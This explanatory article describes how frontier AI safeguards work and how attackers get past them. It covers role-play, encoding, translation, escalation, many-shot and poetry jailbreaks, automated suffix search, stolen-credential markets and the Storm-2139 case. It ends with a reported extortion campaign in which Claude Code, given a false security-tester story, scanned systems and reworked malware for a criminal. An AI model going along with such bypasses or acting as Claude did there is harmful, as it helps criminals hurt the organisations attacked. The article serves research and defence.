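# Adversarial attacks on the safeguards of frontier AI systems

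## What protects a deployed AI model and what counts as breaking it

An adversarial attack on an AI system's safeguards is an attempt to get past the measures that keep people from using the system for harm. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that answer written requests and increasingly operate other software on a user's behalf. Frontier models are the most capable of these at a given time. Their developers sell access to the public, and much of what helps a virologist or a network engineer would also help a poisoner or a thief. Developers therefore filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for signs of abuse, reserve certain capabilities for vetted customers, and train their models to decline some requests. Since 2022, outsiders have publicly found ways around such measures for money, intelligence, research or fun.

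### One request through a hosted model

A hosted model runs on servers that its developer controls, so a request has to pass through any safeguards the developer has placed before and after the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, describes one such arrangement. Suppose a user asks Astra to find a flaw in a web browser and write a program that exploits it. The user might be an engineer who wants to repair the browser or a criminal.

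OpenAI's checks begin with the account. People and organisations that do defensive security work can verify their identity and apply for Daybreak, which gives wider access. On tests of writing a demonstration exploit, Astra completed 92% of the tasks under Daybreak's terms and 2.4% without them. For accounts that OpenAI has assessed as higher risk, the model refuses a broader range of security questions that have both good and bad uses than it does for ordinary customers. Anthropic, in a 2025 report on its own safeguards, likewise describes vetting some users by hand and then exempting them from some of its filters. An account check is based on identity and past conduct, not on the current request, so it can loosen or tighten the later layers, or keep the person out altogether.

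The text then goes to a safety classifier, a separate automated system that reads inputs, outputs or the model's internal activity and blocks what looks harmful. Astra's classifier system has two tiers. Fast classifiers sort messages by topic and escalate anything that touches on dangerous biology, chemistry or computer security to a slower model. OpenAI trained this second model to match a response against a list of threats and block high-risk responses. Other systems block harmful inputs before the main model has produced a word. That saves computation, but an input classifier has little information to judge by, since the browser question reads the same whether the engineer or the criminal asks it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a downloadable classifier of this kind, describes the design problem as a trade-off between letting harmful prompts through and blocking legitimate ones.

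A request that gets this far reaches the model, which has been through refusal training to decline harmful requests and bases its response on the whole conversation. With the other layers switched off, Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of hostile cybersecurity prompts, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favors Astra, because OpenAI's attacking programs had written the prompts to defeat earlier models. But half the prompts came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra's result was not only due to training on the same prompts.

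Classifiers also check the answer as the model generates it. In higher-risk uses, the system pauses delivery when Astra's internal activity resembles the patterns that precede harmful content. A separate check then either confirms the harm and blocks the answer or lets the text resume. An output check judges the model's actual words, however innocent the request looked, but it can't take back text that has already reached the user.

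Later review can detect and stop abuse that no single exchange reveals, but it cannot retract answers the model has already given. A user can split a harmful project into steps that are each permissible and spread them over sessions, accounts and products. OpenAI names this risk in its threat analysis. Account-level monitoring looks for patterns of abuse across many requests or accounts. When it finds one, OpenAI may watch the account more closely, tighten its limits, suspend it or ban it. Many requests come through another company's product via an API (an interface through which one program calls another), and banning that company's account could cut off thousands of innocent users. OpenAI therefore lets such companies attach an identifier to each end user, and Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* recommends the same practice.

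It is tempting to multiply. If each of two layers lets 10% of attacks through, the pair ought to let through 1%. The multiplication holds only if the layers fail on unrelated inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact expression for two layers that judge the same input:

share that passes both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares that pass each layer alone, and ρ is the correlation between the layers' failures. If both shares are 10% and the correlation is 0.5, the two layers together let through 5.5%, more than five times the 1% expected from multiplying the shares. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make their errors less alike.

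Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured a stack of seven safeguards. Wherever their data were conclusive, the stack let through more attacks than an estimate based on the individual safeguards had predicted. Much of the overlap in what the safeguards missed came from the requests themselves, some of which succeeded easily whichever safeguard was in place. The false refusal rate was also higher than estimated, at 83% rather than 60%. The protected models were small ones from 2023, so these percentages can't be carried over to a system like Astra. The caution about multiplying the safeguards' separate rates still applies, because it follows from the arithmetic.

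### Three aims of attack

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The attacker is the user, who wants the model's help. The harm usually falls on people outside the conversation, such as the owner of a computer that the user attacks with an exploit the model wrote.

In prompt injection, a third party places instructions in a web page, email or file, and the model acts on them after reading the material during an ordinary task. The user may have done nothing wrong and still lose data or money. OpenAI also applies the term to a user's attempts to override the developer's instructions, which it calls "direct" prompt injection. Those cases belong with jailbreaks because the user is the attacker. The damage from prompt injection depends on what the model can access. A chatbot with no tools can mislead its user, while an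 agent, a model that carries out tasks with software, may be able to send files or make payments.

Some attackers steal a customer's password or access key to use the service itself, and the customer may be billed and blamed for what they do. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for leaked credentials and jailbreaks. A stolen account can also give the attacker its owner's privileges, which makes vetted accounts attractive targets. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak's wider access. Attackers can also copy a model's abilities without a break-in by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. The developer loses part of the advantage it paid for, and the copy may lack the original's safeguards. Classifiers that detect dangerous content are poorly suited to stopping distillation,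 because attackers may be able to do it by asking a very large number of harmless questions.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) separates misuse by people from harmful actions that a model takes without a malicious user. Monitoring can help against both, but an attack on safeguards involves a person who wants them to fail.

### What the attacker can see

Attackers differ widely in what they know about their target, and those who hold the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it up, are in the strongest position. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it outside the developer's control. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on British government tests of systems released up to October 2025, found that basic techniques cheaply remove refusal training from such models. Whoever runs the copy can also leave out the classifiers, and the developer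 cannot repair the copy afterwards. Some developers of hosted models let customers train a model further on their own data. This gives customers much less access than having the weights, but according to the institute it can also create weaknesses that are hard to fix.

An ordinary customer of a hosted model learns much less, often only that the system refused or blocked a request. Testers call access between these two levels grey-box access. OpenAI gave four private firms an interface that reported which stage of its safeguards had blocked an attempt, and its own staff could also read the model's written reasoning and the internal safety policies. Each extra signal helps explain why an attempt failed. A numerical score from a classifier would be especially informative because it would show whether a change had brought the attempt closer to passing.

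The four firms did red teaming, authorised testing in which people or programs act as attackers, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. Because the firms had more access, this is better evidence than the same finding from testers who could see only refusals, although OpenAI set the criteria and reported the outcome. OpenAI's internal searches, which had the most access, did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI says it put mitigations in place.

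### One gap against every request

The defender has to handle every request correctly, in every language and on every dangerous subject, while the attacker can keep trying until something works. Simply repeating a request can work because models do not always give the same answer twice. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time, but the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%.

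By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole class of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. OpenAI concedes that some probably exist for any model built with current methods and aims to make them expensive to find. One part of its automated search for Astra's weaknesses used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single A100, a processor common in AI work, not counting the computing used by the attacking programs.

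The arithmetic overstates the attacker's position in one respect, because it leaves out the consequences of failed attempts and the chance that the provider notices them. On a hosted service, each failure can leave a trace, and the provider can close the account after enough of them. OpenAI also argues that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. A gap in the safeguards that is enough for one answer would have to stay open throughout such a project while people look for it.

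Stricter safeguards tend to produce more false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the share of harmless requests refused also rose, from 1% to 4.7%. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of dangerous requests, pairs each hostile prompt with a harmless one and gives a model separate scores for risky answers and needless refusals, so a model can't do well on both by refusing everything.

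### How testers count success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, on which the safeguard fails. These two shares can differ widely. In the invented test below, a tester tries each of three attacks four times on each of five harmful requests, which makes 60 attempts. The cells under the requests show how many of the four attempts succeeded.

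| Attack | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 | Request 5 | Successful attempts | Requests obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 of 20 | 4 of 5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 5 |
| All | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 of 60 | 4 of 5 |

The success rate of attacks on this same system is 10% per attempt but 80% per request, because at least one attempt worked on four of the five requests. If a tester instead counts the share of attacks that are universal jailbreaks, defined as working on more than three quarters of the requests, the result is one in three, or 33%.

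Some published comparisons have allowed one attack method more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The 89% came from taking the best of 392 responses to each request, while the 31% came from a single response. In their own experiment on Llama 2, an older open-weight model, they submitted harmful requests with no jailbreak 50 times each and got at least one success on 83% of them, not far below the 88% that another study had reported for its best jailbreak.

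The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded, often another language model, introduces its own errors. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each actually fail half the time. A judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each can report failure rates of 60% for the first and 46% for the second if it tends to flag harmless answers from the first and miss harmful ones from the second. The test questions can also be faulty. In one published set of ten supposedly forbidden political requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one that clearly violated the policy the set was meant to test.

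There is no agreed threshold for calling a jailbreak "universal". FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests safeguards, uses the three-quarters bar within one domain of harm (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute also requires the forbidden answers to be about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. This matters because some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse.

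Results also depend on whether the attack is adaptive, meaning that the attacker designs it for the particular defence and revises it after each failure. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, one classifier cut the success rate of an adaptive attack from 74% to 3%, but a different adaptive attack, using a thirtieth of the search effort, got past the classifier 19% of the time. A low success rate is therefore specific to the attacker tested and may not hold for another.

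None of these rates measures how much harm a successful attack allows. In *Explained*, a 2026 Business Standard article, Kumari relays Microsoft's advice to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, and not by the technique alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, has drafted a rating scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. It gives most weight to capability gain, meaning what an attacker can do with the bypassed model that other available tools don't allow. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, a bypass that yields only an attack already for sale on the black market would rate zero for capability gain, however reliably it worked.

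## How safety training was bypassed, 2022–2024

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, much of its protection against misuse came from refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers first train a model to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, a stage called pretraining that supplies most of its knowledge and skill. They then train it to follow instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer, which for a harmful request is usually a refusal. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*, published in August 2022, had put learning from human feedback at the centre of the company's work on making AI act as people intend. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, published five days after ChatGPT's release,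 Jan Leike of OpenAI explained his confidence in a plan that included perfecting RLHF.

Nobody can write down every way of asking for something harmful, so refusal training is only useful if it generalises. A model trained to refuse some thousands of requests also has to refuse others that mean the same thing but look different. There was reason to expect this, since researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that safety training carried over from one language to another. In the online discussion of *Concrete reasons for hope about AI*, one participant wrote that, in their experience, RLHF generalised harmlessness across subjects at least as well as it generalised ability. The training worked on plainly worded requests and kept improving. OpenAI reported that GPT-4, released in March 2023, responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. But users had been posting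 jailbreaks on social media since ChatGPT's first days, and most of these put the request differently.

Researchers had known for about a decade that image recognition has a similar weakness, in which small changes to a picture can make a program misidentify what it shows. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best defences are almost never used in practice, because they need too much computation, make the program worse at ordinary pictures and usually stop only a narrowly defined kind of attack. It adds that detectors for doctored images also failed, since an attacker could fool the detector and the recogniser together. The parallel with chatbots is imperfect, because a jailbreak gets a model to do competently something its developer tried to train out of it, rather than causing it to make a mistake.

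### Two causes

In July 2023, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early systematic explanation, tracing the failures to two features of how developers train models. One is competing objectives: training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, for following instructions and for being safe. These goals usually agree, but an attacker looks for a request where they conflict, so that refusing would go against behaviour the rest of the training strongly favours.

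Wei and colleagues point to the quantity that training maximised in InstructGPT, the OpenAI system on whose method GPT-4 was based. In words, it has roughly this form:

score = preference reward − β × (departure from the earlier model) + γ × (success at predicting ordinary text)

The developer chooses the weights β and γ. The last two terms keep the model from losing its general abilities as training increases its reward, so the developer can't drop them. But they also trade some safety for fluency, even during safety training. Wei and colleagues did not expect scale to remove this tradeoff, because a larger model trained on the same score has it too.

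The other cause is mismatched generalisation, meaning that safety training does not cover everything the model can do. During pretraining a model learns rare languages, codes, file formats and literary styles. Few of these appear in safety training, so the model may understand a request in an unusual form and answer it as it would any other. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes the gap to the relatively small amount of data used in safety training. With so few examples, the model can learn their patterns instead of the harm they have in common.

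To test their account, Wei and colleagues ran 30 methods against GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They designed most of the methods from the two principles and took others from a public website where users voted for their favourite jailbreaks. The 32 harmful requests came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming, and were a hard test because the companies had used such examples to guide safety training. Without any attack, GPT-4 complied with 3% of the requests and Claude with none. For every request, at least one method succeeded against each model. The team then tried its three best methods on 317 requests it had not looked at while designing the attacks. At least one of the three worked on 96% of these requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. The researchers did not grade the answers for accuracy.

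Better evidence for the explanation came from control versions of the attacks. GPT-4 complied with 25% of the harmful requests when one attack included instructions that made a refusal hard to phrase. It complied with none when the researchers reversed the meaning of those instructions. We would expect this result if the pressure to follow instructions made GPT-4 comply. The evidence is still indirect, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, because they could not see how either company had trained its models. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) described the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for particular failures as insufficiently understood.

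### How the common jailbreaks worked

In role-play, the user asks the model to speak as a character or continue a story. A model trained to follow instructions tends to stay in character, and it is unclear whether the rules about refusing still apply inside a fiction. The most successful role-play jailbreak that Wei and colleagues took from the public website worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% to GPT-4. It never worked on Claude v1.3, apparently because Anthropic had trained that model to refuse harmful role-play. However, Claude also refused a harmless request framed in the same way, and other methods still got it to answer all 32 harmful requests.

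Attackers can also exploit the same conflict between helpfulness and safety by lying about their purpose, which is harder to prevent through training. The Indian Express reported in May 2026 that researchers at LayerX, a security firm, had got Claude to attack a computer network by saying they were testing the network's defences. LayerX had told Anthropic about the loophole weeks earlier, but it was still open. Closing it might have stopped companies from testing their own networks. As with the browser request described earlier, only outside information, such as an identity check, can distinguish a genuine tester from an attacker.

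Disguised wording depends on mismatched generalisation. The attacker respells, encodes or paraphrases a request so that the model can still work out its meaning but it no longer resembles the examples from safety training. Wei and colleagues found that one common encoding was useless against GPT-3.5 Turbo, which misunderstood the request or strayed from it 91% of the time. GPT-4 was more vulnerable because it could read the encoding, and it gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms have to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a simple filter cannot flag a request written in a code it cannot read.

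Translating a request into a language with little written material can also get it past safety training. Developers have far more safety examples in English than in such languages, but a model may still have learned enough of the language in pretraining to answer. Because encoded requests had succeeded, Wei and colleagues were wary of earlier reports that safety training carried over between languages. It is hard to say how much of the gap between languages remains, since the large tests of 2025 and 2026 discussed below were not designed to compare them.

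In gradual escalation, the attacker starts a conversation with harmless questions and moves towards the harmful one in small steps, so each request differs little from one the model has just answered. This probably works for two reasons. The conversation so far makes another helpful answer the natural continuation, and refusal training built mostly on single harmful requests gives a model little practice in recognizing when a series of questions is leading to a harmful one. In 2023 Wei and colleagues listed multi-turn attacks among the open questions, and these attacks have since become a standard part of testing.

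Very long inputs became a way to bypass safety training as developers increased the amount of text a model could take in at once. Language models can learn patterns from their input without further training, which is called in-context learning. An input containing many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests can therefore outweigh the training to refuse. Anil and colleagues described this in 2024 and found it in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta, so it was not specific to one company's training method. They also found that the effect follows a power law, which *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) confirmed on a small Llama model. Under a pure power law, each doubling of the number of examples cuts the negative logarithm of the harmful answer's probability by the same proportion. Defenders can use the curve to estimate from short inputs how a model will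 behave on longer ones. As of May 2025, *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* still listed keeping safety steady across input lengths as a task for future research.

### Automated search and transfer

People had invented most of these tricks by hand, which took ingenuity, and the results were often fragile. A program can automate an attack on images by adjusting each pixel slightly and keeping the changes that bring the attack closer to success. Words can't be adjusted slightly in this way, and before 2023 most attempts to automate attacks on chat models had failed or worked poorly.

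In July 2023 Zou and colleagues showed that a program could find text that, when added to a harmful request, often got a model to comply. The program ran its search on small open-weight models, but the text it found could also work on models it had never had access to. The researchers then sent 388 harmful requests to hosted models, trying a few such texts with each request and counting it as a success if any of them worked. They succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 66.0% to Google's PaLM 2, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. Without the added text, GPT-4 had complied with 8% of the requests and the others with less than 2%.

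This transfer between models changed opinion because it weakened the protection that private weights had seemed to give. A company that didn't release its model's weights could suppose that attackers had to experiment on its own service, where it could watch them and close their accounts. Now attackers could do most of the work on a downloaded model, send the company only the finished attack, and try the same attack on other companies' products. Zou and colleagues, who had shared their preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, asked whether developers should keep repairing models that could already produce harmful material, given how badly such repairs had gone in image recognition.

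The researchers' own results gave some reason for caution about how well the attacks transfer between models. The open-weight models in the search included Vicuna, whose makers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, and attacks transfer more easily between a model and a partial copy of it. That may explain much of the success against OpenAI's models. Claude 2 resisted almost all the attacks, though the researchers suspected that a filter in front of its chat service had helped. Running the search for longer could also make the text less effective on other models, because it fitted the search models too closely. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the 2023 attacks as transferring between models only "to some extent". Automated search has become an ordinary tool of defence, as in OpenAI's large search for weaknesses in Astra, described earlier.

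### The arithmetic of repetition

An attacker can repeat a request by hand or use a program to make thousands of attempts. Under the earlier formula for k independent tries, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, a success rate p of 1% per try gives about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries.

Real attempts fit this calculation less neatly, partly because p varies so much between requests. Suppose that half the requests in a test succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average is 1%, as before, but after 100 tries at each request the attacker will have succeeded on about 43% of them instead of 63%, and further tries can't raise the figure above 50%. A request that has failed 100 times is probably one of those that never succeed.

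Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a less extreme version of this in real data. They used results from another team, which had attacked Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 repeatedly with 159 harmful requests. On each request taken alone, the formula held, and the chance that every attempt would fail shrank exponentially. Averaged over all the requests, success usually rose much more slowly, following a power law:

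−log(average success rate after k tries) ≈ a × k⁻ᵇ

The constants a and b depend on the model and the kind of attack. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this power law arises when the set includes enough requests with a tiny chance of success per attempt. Most requests succeed early, and the few very hard ones then slow the rise in the average success rate. The small Llama 3 model did not follow the power law because every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts.

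Testers can use this result to forecast what a persistent attacker would achieve, by estimating from a limited number of tries how p varies across requests. On artificial data with a known answer, this method predicted the exponent b with about a tenth of the error of the usual curve-fitting. However, *Escaping Alignment* (2026) shows that any finite test set follows the power law only until its single hardest request accounts for most of the remaining failures, after which the failure rate falls exponentially. This happens sooner in a small set, so a tester who extrapolates from a few dozen requests could conclude that persistence will soon defeat every refusal, when a larger set would have included requests that take far more tries to succeed.

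On a live service, the tries also affect each other. An attacker who reads a refusal and changes the approach may raise the chance of success on the next try. Repeating a request in the same conversation may lower it, because the earlier refusal is now part of the text that the model continues. If a developer has turned off the randomness in a model's answers, repeating an identical request will normally produce the same refusal. The provider may also notice the failures and restrict the account. The 63% is therefore a good reason not to trust the result of a single try, but it is not a reliable prediction of any particular attacker's success.

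### Conversations in 2026

In May 2026, Cisco published *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models, whose weights are not public, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts, in which the attacker sends one message and gets one reply. The multi-turn test consisted of 6,986 attacks across 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The table gives results for seven of the models, rounded to whole numbers.

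| Model | Single-turn attack success rate | Multi-turn attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

GPT-5.4 is level with Claude Opus 4.5 and well ahead of Nova 2 Lite in the first column, but does worse than both in the second. The two Grok rows show the same model with reasoning mode off and on, and their results in conversation differ by 45 percentage points. A company that builds a product on Grok could therefore change its exposure to attacks a great deal by changing that setting.

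Cisco's results also show that older types of jailbreak still work on some models. Role-play was the most successful of the five multi-turn strategies, succeeding in 30% of attacks across all the models, and gradual escalation was the least successful, at 20%. For each strategy, the success rate was at least 79 percentage points higher against the most vulnerable model than against the least vulnerable one. In the single-turn test, mild paraphrase succeeded 29% of the time. These methods had all been public for years, so the large differences between models suggest that some developers had done much more than others to train against them.

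It is less clear how much of the gap between the two columns comes from conversation itself. An attacker with several turns can always stop after one, so extra turns can't by themselves make a model safer. Yet all three of Amazon's Nova models did better in the multi-turn test, by 26 to 35 points. The two tests must have differed in something else, probably the prompts, and that could account for part of the rise in other models too. The multi-turn rate also counts individual attacks, nearly five per conversation, so it does not measure the share of conversations in which an attacker eventually succeeded.

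Conley and Chang chose difficult prompts and tested the models without the filters that a finished product would normally have. They counted responses containing profanity and hate speech as successful attacks, along with more dangerous material. The success rates are therefore useful for comparing models but tell us little about how often real users cause harm. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells security products for AI systems. Its AI Defense site hosts a leaderboard based on such tests, and the report advises buyers to demand multi-turn results or commission independent tests. This is no reason to dismiss the figures, but nobody outside Cisco has checked how it labelled the outcomes.

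Chang, quoted on the missing filters in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, said that guardrails reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, and that the base model "sets the floor" for any product built on it. An earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models found that multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn ones. Chang's point applies especially to those models, since anyone who downloads one may run it with no other safeguard.

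### Verse

Attackers could disguise a harmful request without encoding or misspelling it. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, reported that rewriting harmful requests as verse got past the safeguards of many of the 25 models they tested, from nine developers. Twenty poems written by hand, each tried once in a single message, succeeded 62% of the time on average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with all twenty, while OpenAI's GPT-5 nano complied with none.

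The researchers also had a language model turn 1,200 harmful requests from a standard industry test into verse. These poems are the better evidence because the same models also received the prose originals. The average success rate rose from 8% in prose to 43% in verse. It rose in all 12 categories of harm, which fits Wei and colleagues' account that the weakness lay in how the models recognised harmful requests, whatever the subject.

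The word "universal" in the title is an overstatement. Verse raised the compliance rate by 62 percentage points for DeepSeek's models and 57 for Google's, but by only 7 for OpenAI's and 3 for Anthropic's. One Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, complied slightly less often with verse than with prose. Some developers had therefore greatly reduced mismatched generalisation by late 2025, at least for this kind of disguise. But Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 10% of the converted requests and 45% of the handwritten poems, so a low score on mechanically produced verse did not guarantee resistance to more carefully written poems.

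Bisconti and colleagues noticed that smaller models often refused more poems than larger ones from the same developer, and suggested that the smaller models might not have understood the metaphors. This would resemble GPT-3.5's failure to read encoded requests. The evidence is thin. GPT-5 nano complied with none of the twenty handwritten poems, GPT-5 mini with one and GPT-5 with two, so each step in the supposed trend is a difference of one poem.

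There are other reasons to treat the exact rates with care. Three language models judged the answers, and people checked 600 of them. The researchers call their rates a likely lower bound, but note that model judges tend to label too many answers harmful. They did not establish whether metre, metaphor or storytelling caused the effect. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), a follow-up on Portuguese verse, noted that the original had not yet been peer reviewed. Bisconti co-founded Dexai, an AI company whose laboratory took part in the research.

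In a May 2026 Indian Express article, Bisconti said that poetry was only one of many styles that could get a request past a model's guardrails. If he is right, training a model on harmful poems would fix only that weakness, much as training against role-play did for Claude v1.3. An Anthropic spokesperson replied in the article that Claude has several layers of protection and that "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others." Neither the verse study nor Cisco's comparison tested this claim, because both measured models without the extra filters that a finished product may have.

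## How criminals made money from access to AI models, 2023–2026

A criminal can make money from an AI model by selling access to it, or by using it to save labour on a crime that would be profitable without it, such as fraud or extortion. Either may require a jailbreak, but often someone else's account, a false story, or a request that looks like ordinary office work is enough.

### Stolen and discounted accounts

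A program that uses a hosted model sends an API key, a string of characters that identifies the account to charge. A web browser stores a session token, which keeps a person logged in. Anyone who copies one of these can often use the account without a password or second login check, and the owner gets the bill. Thieves collect them with infostealers, malicious programs that copy login data from infected computers. Okta, a company that sells login security, lists recent losses of $25,000 for a software architect, $600,000 in credits for an AI testing organisation and nearly $1 million for a third victim.

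On 2 August 2026, somebody posted data from 5,871 infected machines to the messaging service Telegram. Dealers give such collections away to attract subscribers. Okta searched this one and found 561 different login tokens for Anthropic's services, 164 of them unexpired, and 24 working API keys for four AI-related services. Okta's conclusion that most of the machines held AI-related tokens is true only if Google logins count, and those also open a person's email and the rest of their Google account. Anthropic tokens were on 404 machines, about 7%. Even an unexpired token may be useless if the owner has noticed the theft and locked the account. However, this was one small free sample, and a single stolen key caused the $600,000 loss.

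Gizmodo describes Telegram markets that sell such logins with 24-hour support, money-back guarantees and bulk discounts. The security company Sophos saw newcomers to criminal forums offer keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok and quickly attract interest.

Other sellers steal from the developers and cloud companies rather than from those companies' customers. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* examines services that offer access at 70% to 90% below the official subscription price. One of them, Poison Claude, explained in its advertising that it collects cloud accounts that come with free promotional credit, such as the $100 that Amazon gives new customers. It routes its customers' requests through these accounts and charges 5% to 15% of the official price. Each $100 of credit therefore brings in $5 to $15, so the business is profitable only if each account costs less than that to obtain. A configuration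 mistake revealed that Poison Claude had 881 users.

Some buyers of access want a lower price, some want to hide their identity from the developer, and some are in China, where people often can't get direct access to American frontier models. The seller can read everything buyers send, substitute a cheaper model, or keep the exchanges for resale or distillation. One seller took $40 for an account with an AI video service and falsely promised that it would become a paid membership after the trial.

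Okta also counted more than 105,000 automated attempts to register with an AI video service that offered free trials, all from 251 internet addresses. Its technical post dates the attempts between June 2023 and July 2026, but *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) places them within one month of 2026. The total may be right, but because the dates conflict, it can't be used to measure how fast the fraud was growing.

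Poison Claude, which resold access to Anthropic's models at a discount, passed its customers' prompts to the models and returned the answers, so the models' refusal training still applied to harmful requests. The service mainly weakened account-level monitoring, because Anthropic saw a changing pool of accounts rather than hundreds of separate customers.

Criminals also sell subscriptions to chatbots that supposedly refuse nothing. The security company Rapid7 found that some of these services were useful to criminals, while others merely repackaged public models at inflated prices. One service, Xanthorox, offered "jailbroken" models that relied on commercial APIs, so its seller had to keep both the jailbreak and the supply of accounts working. Rapid7 notes that many of these services don't last long, and the need to maintain both may be one reason.

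### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, alleging that they belonged to a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, members collected customers' login details that were exposed in public sources and used them to enter AI services, including Microsoft's service for using OpenAI's models. They then bypassed the safeguards, altered what the services could do, and resold access with detailed instructions for making forbidden content. Much of that content was sexual imagery of celebrities, made without their consent.

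Microsoft divides the network into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the tools, providers adapted and sold them, often at several price levels, and users made the images. This let a few people with the skill to get past the safeguards serve many without it. An email to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one service reselling access had more than 3,500 users, but the sender was anonymous, and some suspected members of the network were writing to the lawyers to blame each other.

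The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the operation depended on. After the filings became public in January 2025, people in the group's channels guessed at the defendants' identities and posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. In late February, Microsoft named four defendants, based in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam (Claims Journal, 2025). It had also identified two members in Florida and Illinois but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations.

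Microsoft cites the quarrelling as a sign that the suit was a powerful deterrent. The quarrelling is reasonable evidence that the seizure disrupted this group, but not that the customers stopped buying from other sellers. The complaint is one side's account, though the defendants can contest it in court and a judge found it persuasive enough to grant an injunction. Microsoft kept the prompts and images out of its filings to stop them from spreading, so the public record doesn't show exactly how the tools got past the filters.

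### The extortion campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs on the user's computer, to break into computer systems. The criminal may have attacked at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

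The operator gave Claude standing instructions with a cover story that the user was an authorised security tester working under support contracts. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped the operator enter networks and collect passwords, and reworked malicious software when security products detected it. It then sorted the stolen material, which included medical records, bank details and documents from a defence contractor.

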